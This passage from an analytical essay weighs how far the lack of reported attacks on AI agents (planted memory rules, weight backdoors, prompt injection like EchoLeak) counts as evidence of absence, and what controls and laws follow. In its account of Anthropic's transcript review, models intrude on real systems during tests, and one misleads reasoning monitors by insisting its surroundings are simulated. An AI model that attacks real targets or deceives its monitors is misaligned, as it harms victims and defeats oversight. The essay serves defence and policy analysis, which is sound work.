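
Let p be the probability, before the search, that a complete case has occurred, and let s be the sensitivity of the record. A search can come up empty in two ways. Either there was no case, which has probability 1 − p, or there was one and the record missed it, which has probability p(1 − s). The updated belief is the second probability divided by the sum of both:

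$$P(\text{case}\mid\text{none found})=\frac{p(1-s)}{(1-p)+p(1-s)}=\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

If 1,000 threats each have a 30 per cent chance of having produced a case, about 300 of them will have produced one and 700 will not. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the record includes 270 of the 300 and misses 30. A reviewer would then find no case for 730 threats, of which 30 (about 4 per cent) have in fact produced one. With a sensitivity of 0.1, the record includes only 30 of the 300, so the reviewer would find no case for 970 threats, of which 270 (about 28 per cent) have produced one.

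| Belief before the search | After finding none, s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% |
| 80% | 78% | 67% | 29% |

The formula is simpler with odds, because an empty search multiplies the odds of a case by 1 − s. The formula assumes that reviewers never accept a false case as real, and it does not determine p. The demonstrations of each step that Matsuoka collected are a reason not to set p at zero, but they do not establish its value. Two sensible people could start with p at 5 and 80 per cent. With a poor record, they would disagree almost as much after an empty search as before it, and even a very good record would leave them at 0.5 and 29 per cent.

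### What has to happen before a case reaches a reviewer

Sensitivity is easier to estimate in parts. The values below are invented, and each applies only to cases that have passed the earlier stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | Chance | Share of all cases remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that something went wrong | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Recognition | Someone works out that an attacker had compromised an agent | 0.5 | 0.25 |
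| Disclosure | Someone who knows publishes enough to identify the case | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Retrieval | The reviewer finds the report and understands what it describes | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Although none of these values is especially low, only 8 per cent of cases would appear in the record. Finding no reports would therefore lower a 30 per cent belief in the threat to just over 28 per cent.

Reviewers control only the bottom row. If they found every published report, sensitivity would rise from 0.08 to 0.10, which would hardly change the result. If every victim kept good logs and investigated its losses thoroughly, making detection and recognition certain, sensitivity would rise to 0.32.

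With a sensitivity of 0.08, even ten real cases could easily all stay hidden. If the record misses each one independently, the chance that it misses them all is

$$(1-0.08)^{10}\approx 0.43$$

It would take 36 cases to give the reviewers a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Cases are probably not independent, which makes the absence of reports even weaker evidence. Suppose that one agent product in ten keeps memory logs good enough to give each case an 80 per cent chance of being reported, while the other nine keep logs too poor for any case to be reported. The average sensitivity is still 0.08. But if an attacker exploits one flaw in one product, all ten cases involve that product, and there is about a 90 per cent chance that it is one of the nine with poor logs.

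Sensitivity also depends on how a case is defined. For the fleet-wide destruction in Matsuoka's strict graph, detection would be nearly certain and disclosure very likely. Recognition might still fail, because a company that has lost its files and backups may never find the rule that caused the loss. With invented values of 1, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, sensitivity is about 0.51, and a search that finds no reports lowers a belief of 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. For a single false payment, with a sensitivity of 0.08, the same belief would fall only to 4.6 per cent. The absence of reports is therefore moderate evidence against the fleet-wide destruction but very weak evidence against the false payment.

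### Recent silence and old silence

A case from last month has had little time to become public. Suppose half of all cases eventually become public and findable and, of those, a tenth do so within a month, half within six months and nine tenths within two years. The reader starts with a 30 per cent belief that a case occurred in each period below.

| When the period ended | Sensitivity so far | Belief after finding none |
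|---|---|---|
| One month ago | 0.05 | 29% |
| Six months ago | 0.25 | 24% |
| Two years ago | 0.45 | 19% |

Disclosure can take several months. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions, the earliest from April, and in September it disclosed another from January.

Reporting delays matter more when the use of agents is growing. If use doubled every six months, half of all the work agents had ever done would fall in the last six months. Roughly half of the opportunities for an attack would then fall in the period for which the record is least complete. A review of "sources through 5 August" covers only reports published by that date, so it is much less informative about attacks in July than about earlier ones.

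### How large could the true rate be?

Finding no cases in a sample also puts a limit on how common they are. Suppose that a share q of all agents carry a planted rule. If investigators examine n agents chosen at random and never miss a planted rule, the chance that they find none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of q that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

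If 300 agents are checked and none is compromised, the rule of three used by statisticians suggests that the true share of compromised agents is probably below 1 per cent. The share could be zero or nearly 1 per cent.

Investigators do miss things, so the rule needs a correction. If an examination catches a planted rule with probability s, the limit becomes

$$q\approx\frac{3}{ns}$$

With 300 agents, the limit is 2 per cent if the sensitivity is 0.5 and 10 per cent if it is 0.1. At the lower sensitivity, the survey has ruled out very little.

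Here n is the number of agents that someone has examined, which excludes the millions that nobody has inspected. The agents must also be separate observations. The invented bookkeeping company runs 300 agents with one shared memory, so inspecting that memory through each agent would count as only one observation.

The public record therefore cannot supply such a limit, because incident databases do not count the agents that investigators checked and found clean.

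When a survey of known sample size finds no cases, it should report the upper limit on the rate alongside the zero. "No planted rules in 300 agents, so at most about 1 per cent" is harder to misread than "no planted rules found". Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticise a trial whose researchers concluded that removing the adenoids does not prevent ear infections, although the confidence interval included a reduction in risk of 18 percentage points. The trial was designed to detect a reduction of 25 points.

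### How vets show that a disease is absent

Veterinary authorities have the same problem when a country wants to export cattle and has to show that its herds are free of a disease. They cannot test every animal perfectly. They choose a design prevalence, which is the lowest level of infection that the survey has to be able to detect, and test enough animals to have a good chance of finding at least one infected animal if the disease is that common. For a random sample from a large population, the sensitivity of the whole survey is

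$$S=1-(1-P^{*}s)^n$$

where P\* is the design prevalence and s is the sensitivity of the test. At a design prevalence of 1 per cent, a perfect test needs 299 animals to make S at least 0.95. A test that catches 90 per cent of infected animals needs 332. If the test caught only 8 per cent, the survey would need 3,744.

The authorities can then replace s with S in the formula for updating belief. If they started with a 30 per cent belief that the disease was present at the design prevalence or above, a clean survey with S at 0.95 would lower it to about 2 per cent. The survey becomes weaker evidence as time passes. If there is a 5 per cent chance that infected animals arrive during the next year, the belief rises to about 7 per cent unless a new survey lowers it.

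Agent security lacks most of what makes this work.

| What the method relies on | Livestock | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| A list to sample from | Many countries register herds and often individual animals | There is no public list of agents in use |
| A test of known sensitivity | Laboratories try tests on animals whose infection status they know | There are partial measurements for some backdoors in weights, and no standard test for planted memories |
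| Reports of suspected cases | Owners and vets must report many serious diseases | Reporting duties mostly depend on severe harm |
| Spread | An infectious disease left alone tends to reach the design prevalence | A planted note can stay in one agent indefinitely |
| A stable target | The disease does not study the testing plan | An attacker can try an implant against known tests before using it |
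| Control over new arrivals | Quarantine and movement records | Agents read new emails and web pages all day |

Spread is the least obvious of these conditions. A design prevalence of 1 per cent suits an infection that would soon exceed that level, because surveyors who miss the first infected cow will probably detect the outbreak later. An attacker who wants money from one import firm has no reason to infect 1 per cent of all agents, so even a perfectly run survey could find no compromised agents while that firm lost its money.

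An attacker's ability to adapt also means that a sensitivity measured last year may no longer hold. Matsuoka cites a study in which Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Many of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attackers who adapted to them beat most of the twelve more than 90 per cent of the time.

One organisation can still meet several of the conditions for its own agents. The bookkeeping company has a complete list of its agents and can read their shared memory. It can also plant harmless test rules to measure how often its staff find them. A clean result would then be good evidence about that company's agents, but not about anyone else's.

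### What Anthropic found when it looked back

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a rare search of past records for unreported intrusions. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its records of 141,006 test runs, and by the following day it had found the three incidents. They involved six runs, four of which hit the same organisation. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing had noticed the intrusion.

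Two victims are far too few to estimate a detection rate. Even if victims detected 77 per cent of such intrusions, they would miss two in a row about one time in twenty. But the case shows that real intrusions can go unreported by their victims, including one in which the model got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

Anthropic's own lack of reports is more informative. The company had transcripts of the runs, some of them since April, but it started looking for this kind of event only after another company's disclosure. Logs make detection possible, but someone still has to search them for the right kind of event.

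The registry's security systems detected malware in the package that one model had published and automatically removed it. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone at the registry knew an AI model had written the package.

Anthropic had used AI agents to choose which transcripts to scan in this search, and the agents missed a set from runs that also had internet access. In September, Anthropic reported that it had come across this set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the organisation due to investigate the incidents. The set contained the January intrusion, which brought the total to seven runs in four incidents. The original search had therefore found three of at least four incidents, even though Anthropic held all the transcripts and had good reason to search thoroughly.

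Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The scan is much better evidence of absence than the original search because it did not depend on anyone choosing the right transcripts in advance. But finding four known incidents is a weak test of the scan, since one that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

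A reviewer that reads a model's written reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tried its new monitors of this kind on the main incidents, they would have missed the malicious package, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. The large scan did catch that incident, but any cases it missed may also involve reasoning that makes a real attack look harmless.

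These figures do not give a rate for office agents, because the models had been told to attack a target and ran without the usual safeguards, and nobody had planted a rule in them. The evidence about records applies better to office agents. A company with full transcripts did not notice real intrusions for months and missed one when it first searched. A small firm that keeps its agent's logs for 30 days, or keeps none, would probably do worse.

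### Hidden backdoors in released models

Matsuoka also knew of no publicly confirmed backdoor in the weights of a released model. How much this should lower belief in such backdoors depends on how many models people have tested and how well the tests work. There is some evidence on how well they work.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what it sets off. It takes advantage of the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

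1. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data.
2. It picks out strings from those fragments that could be the trigger.
3. It puts each candidate into prompts and checks whether the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest, and whether the output becomes unusually predictable.
4. It ranks the candidates by how strongly they show these signs.

Microsoft, whose researchers built the scanner, says in its announcement that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner does not always need the exact phrase.

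Matsuoka cites a scanner that caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These samples are small, and the results cover only backdoors that produce a fixed output. The 95 per cent interval for the detection rate is roughly 74 to 95 per cent, and the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent. In six models trained to write insecure code when triggered, where the output varies, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

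A clean scan is strong evidence against the kind of backdoor the scanner was built to find. If someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has such a backdoor, a clean result from a scanner with a sensitivity of 0.88 lowers that chance to about 0.12 per cent.

The absence of public reports is much weaker evidence than a clean scan, because most models are never scanned. Suppose that researchers have scanned 2 per cent of public models, that their tools would catch half of the backdoors an attacker might use, and that they would publish 80 per cent of what they found. The chance that a backdoor in any one model would be publicly reported is then 0.8 per cent, so the absence of a report lowers a 30 per cent belief that the model has a backdoor to only 29.8 per cent. Outsiders cannot run this scanner on a model that its developer offers only as an online service, because the scanner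 needs the model's files.

Later tests suggest that half may be too high. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of the scanner's basic assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor. The check covered one backdoor and did not run the whole scanner, but it suggests that a trigger based on tone leaks much less than a fixed phrase.

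In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tried to recover the triggers without the training data or a clean copy for comparison. Three methods that search for a trigger by optimising the prompt never found one, and instead found strings that jailbreak the model in general. Testing candidates one at a time worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the list of roughly 24,000 candidates always included the planted trigger. A real investigator would not know whether the trigger was on the list, and some of the models had no trigger word to find, because the backdoor responded to any discussion of a particular person.

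Results are also poor for deep-learning models more broadly. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) covers more than 30,000 models and finds that detectors designed to work without clean sample data fail on most pre-trained ones, which leads to "a false sense of security".

Scanning far more models would help, but the results would need careful follow-up. Suppose that ten of 10,000 public models have a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It would flag about nine backdoored models and 100 clean ones. Someone would then have to show what a flagged model's suspected trigger does before calling that model a confirmed case.

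### Does this make the threat impossible to refute?

A sceptic could object that this reasoning lets people keep believing in any threat whatever the evidence, because they can blame an absence of reports on incomplete records.

An empty search multiplies the odds that a case has happened by 1 − s, where s is the chance that the search would have found it. This factor can never be more than one, so silence cannot raise the overall belief that a case has happened. It is therefore a mistake to treat a lack of reports as proof of stealthy attackers, although silence can make a stealthy attack more likely while making an attack of any kind less likely. Suppose a reader gives a 15 per cent chance to a noisy version of the attack, which the record would show 90 per cent of the time, and another 15 per cent to a stealthy version, which it would show 10 per cent of the time, and that only one of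 the two can have happened. After an empty search, the noisy version falls to about 2 per cent and the stealthy one rises to about 16, so belief in the attack as a whole falls from 30 to about 18 per cent. The reader can fairly conclude that any remaining danger is probably stealthy, but should also be less worried than before.

A low estimate of s can be tested. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer points out that scientists who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence even when they had little hope of finding any, and defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. For agents, the related hypotheses concern the four parts of sensitivity. An experimenter could plant harmless notes in the agents of consenting firms, arrange small losses, and count how many firms noticed the loss and how many traced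 it to the note. If most firms did both, anyone who had assumed 0.25 for detection and recognition together would have to raise that estimate, and years without reports would become stronger evidence of absence.

Some searches would lower belief substantially if they found nothing:

- **A random survey of agents' memories.** Investigators examine 1,000 agents with a method that finds 80 per cent of planted test rules. If 1 per cent of all such agents carried a malicious rule, the chance of finding none would be about one in 3,000. The upper limit after a clean survey would be just under 0.4 per cent.
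- **A second look at ordinary losses.** Investigators take 500 wrong payments that firms have put down to agent error or invoice fraud and trace each one through complete logs. If none leads back to planted text, such attacks probably explain less than 0.6 per cent of those losses. This tests recognition directly, which a search of published reports cannot do.
- **Reviews of providers' own records.** Companies that run agents for many customers repeat Anthropic's exercise on real use, with test cases that the searchers don't know about hidden among the transcripts.
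- **Scans of the most widely used public models.** Several teams apply different methods to the same list of models and publish the clean results along with the suspicious ones.

Each of these would test a claim about how common the attack is in a known group of agents or models, but could not refute the claim that it has happened at least once somewhere, because a sample would almost certainly miss a single case among millions of agents.

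People who believe in the threat can avoid the sceptic's charge by stating, before the search begins, what result would change their minds. If a survey then finds nothing and they reply that the implants are too subtle for its method to detect, they are defending a narrower hypothesis than the one they started with. The narrower hypothesis needs its own estimate of p, no higher than the share they gave it at the start, and a search that could find such implants.

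## What should be done while no complete case is known?

How much evidence a decision needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who would bear it. The import firm can tell its clerk to phone a supplier before paying a new account, even if nobody has ever proved that a planted note caused a loss, because a needless call wastes only five minutes. Before announcing that it was the first confirmed victim of such an attack, the firm would need evidence for every step, because a false announcement could send other companies looking for the wrong problem.

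| Decision | Who pays for a false alarm | Who pays for a miss | Reasonable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing a first case | People wrongly blamed, defenders who chase the wrong cause, and the investigators, whose reputation suffers | Later victims, who get no warning | Evidence for every step and for the links between them, with an outside check |
| Patching a product | The vendor, and customers if the patch breaks something | Mostly the customers | One demonstration that others can repeat |
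| Changing an agent's permissions | The owner, through slower or lost work | The owner, and anyone whose money or files the agent handles | A plausible route to harm, and a control that costs less than the loss it should prevent |
| Passing a law | Every organisation it covers, possibly for many years | The public, including people who never chose to use an agent | For a duty to disclose, a credible hazard; for a restriction, evidence about the size of the risk and that the measure works |

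For a yes-or-no decision, let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting is the better choice if the probability that the threat is real is above

$$\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a false announcement would do 19 times as much harm as failing to announce a real compromise, investigators should be more than 95 per cent sure before they publish. A patch is justified by any chance of a flaw above 1 per cent if missing the flaw would do 99 times as much harm as patching needlessly. Investigators who are not sure enough to publish can still warn other firms privately about a suspicious email, because that warning claims much less than the announcement of a first case.

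A vendor pays for the patch while its customers bear most of the losses, so it has a reason to set its threshold for patching too high. An agent's owner usually bears much of both the cost of a fix and the losses, and can weigh them directly.

### What prevention is worth

Limiting an agent's permissions costs something every year, so the owner has to compare it with a yearly loss. A control is worth buying if

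$$p \times L \times f > c$$

where p is the chance of the loss in a year, L is its size, f is the share of the expected loss that the control prevents, and c is the control's yearly cost. Suppose a large company sees a 2 per cent chance each year that a planted rule will cost it $50 million, and a control would prevent 60 per cent of that. The expected loss is $1 million a year, of which the control saves $600,000 on average. The company can therefore justify spending up to $600,000 a year on it.

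Here p is the chance that this company suffers a loss next year, which differs from the chance that a case has already happened somewhere. This company's chance also depends on how many agents it runs and how attractive a target it is.

Nobody can estimate p well for an attack with no confirmed cases. The spending limit is proportional to p, so if p could be ten times lower or higher, the limit could be too.

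| Chance of the loss in a year | Spending limit per year |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | $60,000 |
| 2% | $600,000 |
| 20% | $6 million |

A $50,000 control is worth buying at all three values of p, and a $10 million control is not worth buying at any of them. The estimate of p matters only for controls with prices in between. For example, a $1 million control breaks even when p is about 3.3 per cent, so the company needs to decide only whether p is above or below that figure.

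The middle value is not always the right one. If the company thinks all three are equally likely, the average probability is 7.4 per cent and the spending limit rises to about $2.2 million. Nine tenths of that comes from the 20 per cent value. If the company gives that value a weight of one tenth and divides the rest equally between the other two, the limit falls to about $900,000. Most of the effort in estimating p should therefore go into checking whether the highest value is realistic.

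The rule also treats one loss of $50 million as no worse than 50 losses of $1 million each. A company that would go bankrupt from the single loss has good reason to spend more than the rule allows.

Many controls also prevent losses from other causes, and those savings count. Suppose a protected backup costs the bookkeeping company $200,000 a year. Each year it prevents an average of $60,000 in losses from planted rules and $250,000 in losses from disk failures, ordinary malware and staff mistakes. Planted rules alone would not justify the cost, but the backup would pay for itself even if no one ever planted a rule.

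### Blocking every route

Matsuoka uses his attack graph to work out which controls would stop fleet-wide destruction. A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks every route through the graph. It is minimal if leaving any one of its conditions in place would reopen a route. His graph has eight minimal cut sets:

- Each of the six core conditions by itself: the planted rule, its dormancy, its trigger, the agent's authority, a target within reach, and failed recovery.
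- Broadcast of the trigger, together with spread between agents.
- Distribution of the rule before release, seeding of the rule after release, and spread between agents, all together.

All three routes need every core condition, so removing any one condition blocks them all. Defenders who cannot do that have to keep the attack from reaching many agents. The worm route depends on spread between agents, so both of the larger sets include stopping that spread. The other two routes need a broadcast trigger, so defenders can close both by blocking the broadcast. Otherwise, they have to close those routes separately, by checking releases before installation and controlling what agents can write to shared memory.

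The last three core conditions are easier to remove than the first three, because ordinary software can refuse a deletion, make a folder read-only or keep a backup out of the agent's reach without knowing whether a planted rule exists. To remove one of the first three, defenders must know that no malicious rule is hidden in the weights, memory or settings, that any such rule will not survive, or that no trigger will arrive. In the bookkeeping case, the trigger was the end of the quarter, which no message filter can stop.

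A backup does not protect against theft. To prevent theft, Matsuoka advises against giving any agent both unrestricted access to secrets and an unrestricted way to send them out.

For a single firm, limiting the agent's authority is usually the best way to break the chain of an attack. If a separate program holds every payment to a new account until someone has confirmed the account number with the supplier, a note planted in March can't cause a loss in May. The program works the same way whether the false number came from a planted note, a backdoor in the weights, an injected email or the model's own mistake, while a backdoor scanner would help only with the backdoor.

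The Nx attack and the Hugging Face intrusion already justify limiting what an organisation's agents can do. Neither involved a planted rule, so the case for these limits doesn't depend on whether dormant implants exist.

### Assumptions and lost usefulness

The guarantee holds only if every action passes through a gate that the agent can neither change nor bypass. A prompt instruction not to delete files does not qualify, because the model interpreting it may be the compromised part. A gate on the delete command fails if the agent can run a script that overwrites the same files. The gate also needs reliable information. If it checks payments against a supplier list that the agent can edit, an attacker can plant the false account number in that list.

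Matsuoka proposes testing the cut sets by making one gate absolute and letting attackers look for a way around it. The cut sets follow logically from his graph, but he reports no such test, so they still need testing on real systems.

Strong controls can also make an agent less useful. CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text from directing an agent's actions, completed 67 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tests, with the security its designers claimed. Its controls caused at most the remaining third to fail, since an unprotected agent would probably fail some of those tasks too.

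The cost c should include the value of any useful work the control blocks. Suppose the company's agent saves it $3 million a year, and a control costs $100,000 to run. If the control blocks a tenth of the agent's useful work, the total cost is $400,000, which is within the $600,000 limit. If it blocks a fifth, the total is $700,000, which is over the limit, and the company should look for a narrower control.

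Owners may also leave a control switched off. In the laboratory, a sandbox completely stopped AgentWorm, an attack on the OpenClaw framework. But OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and none of the 82 public configurations researchers examined had it turned on. A warning in the prompt interferes less with the agent's work, but the most specific one they tested lowered the attack's success rate only from 65 to 37 per cent. The share of loss prevented, f, has to reflect what people will use. If a sandbox stops every attack but runs on only one agent in ten, it prevents about a tenth of the loss, assuming the agents are otherwise alike.

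### EchoLeak, a repair before any known harm

Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, the crafted-email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls the attack "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to open or click anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to Matsuoka, Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known cases of its use against customers.

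Microsoft was right to repair the service before any victim was known. The demonstration had shown that the attack worked on the product, and Microsoft could make the repair centrally, without customers having to install anything. Either of the two severity ratings would have justified the repair, so the gap between them made no difference to the decision.

Waiting for customers to prove harm would have been an even worse policy for ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent. The stolen data left from the provider's side of the service, so the theft might not have appeared in the customer's network or browser records, and customers might have had no way to collect the proof. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

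A vendor can fix a flaw early without claiming that an attack has happened. Microsoft could treat EchoLeak as urgent while saying that it knew of no victims. Both statements help customers, though only the first indicates how dangerous the flaw was.

### Giving priority to known exploitation

US government agencies have often used a different rule for deciding which flaws to fix first. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 order, gave top priority to vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used, which CISA lists in a catalogue. Under CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, an entry needs an official identification number, reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild and a clear remedy. EchoLeak had a number and a fix but no known exploitation, so it would not have qualified.

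This rule suits an agency with thousands of patches waiting. By CISA's figures, attackers had used less than 4 per cent of known vulnerabilities, so treating all of them as equally urgent would waste most of the effort. At that rate, attackers would use at most 40 out of 1,000 flaws, about 17 of them by the day of disclosure and about 30 within four weeks. An agency that waits for evidence of exploitation will therefore often start patching after attacks have begun.

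Microsoft's position was different because it knew of a working attack on its own product. It had to decide whether to repair that flaw, while an agency has to decide which of many available patches to install first. An agency's decision to give a patch lower priority is not a reason for the vendor to leave the flaw in its product.

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a new directive that makes known exploitation one of four factors. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out the other three as questions:

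- Is the affected system exposed to the public?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

Agencies can answer all three questions without knowing of any victim. That makes the questions better suited to flaws in agents, because a victim may never discover that a planted note caused its loss.

The new directive also lets agencies defer lower-risk repairs and, in some situations, requires them to check whether an attacker got in before the patch. That check is particularly important for agents with memory. If the import firm had patched its mail system in April, the false account number would still have been in the agent's notes in May.

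FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for US government use, told suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

### Should regulation wait for proof of harm?

The dispute over laws is partly about what counts as evidence and partly about what a law would require. In 2024, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of the catastrophic harms it addressed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that lawmakers should first establish the marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

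The case for waiting is strongest when a law would be hard to reverse. Suppose a legislature, fearing hidden backdoors, required every company to scan its model weights. The scans would miss a false instruction in an agent's memory, and companies might keep paying for them long after better controls were available. Casado's test also helps in the import firm's case. If the fraudster could have taken the firm's money just as easily with an ordinary false invoice, the remedy is better payment checks, whether or not the firm uses an agent.

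In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of proof can delay the evidence needed to meet it. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and much of the research funding comes from firms that regulation would affect. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

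A good record can be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* made nine successful flights before the explosion in 1986. Nine successes in nine flights are statistically compatible with a chance of failure as high as 28 per cent per flight.

Casper and colleagues' most useful distinction is between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures.

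They consider two objections. One is that the paperwork would be too burdensome. They reply that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. The other is that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

The first reply is weaker for small companies, which have made no such promises. The second is convincing if officials interpret the reports carefully, but a raw count of incidents could easily mislead them.

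Voluntary disclosure also lets companies reduce their legal risk by not keeping records. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later use the documents. A company that keeps no log of its agent's memory is harder to sue over a planted note, but it also cannot find the note. Requiring companies to keep records would remove the legal advantage of not looking for such notes.

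Others would begin with disclosure and leave open whether to impose restrictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, recommends that policymakers establish "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. California took a similar approach with SB 53, a reporting law it enacted the year after the veto.

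*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of when to act as an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

For attacks on agents, starting with disclosure is the most sensible of these positions, because a duty to keep records is less of a burden than a ban, and the records would help people judge whether a ban is needed. But rules that cover only frontier developers would miss the memory logs and payment records that organisations such as the bookkeeping company hold.

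A better first rule would require large operators of agents with lasting memory to log every memory write and retrieval, and to let independent investigators examine a random sample. The logs would contain customers' private information, so the rule would also have to limit who could read them and for how long.

Lawmakers could also decide in advance what finding would justify a stricter rule. For example, if investigators found malicious instructions in more than 0.5 per cent of the sampled agents that can make payments, all agents that can make payments would need a payment check outside the model. Lawmakers who want to wait for evidence would then know what evidence to look for, and the stricter rule would not depend on a victim first proving a complete attack.
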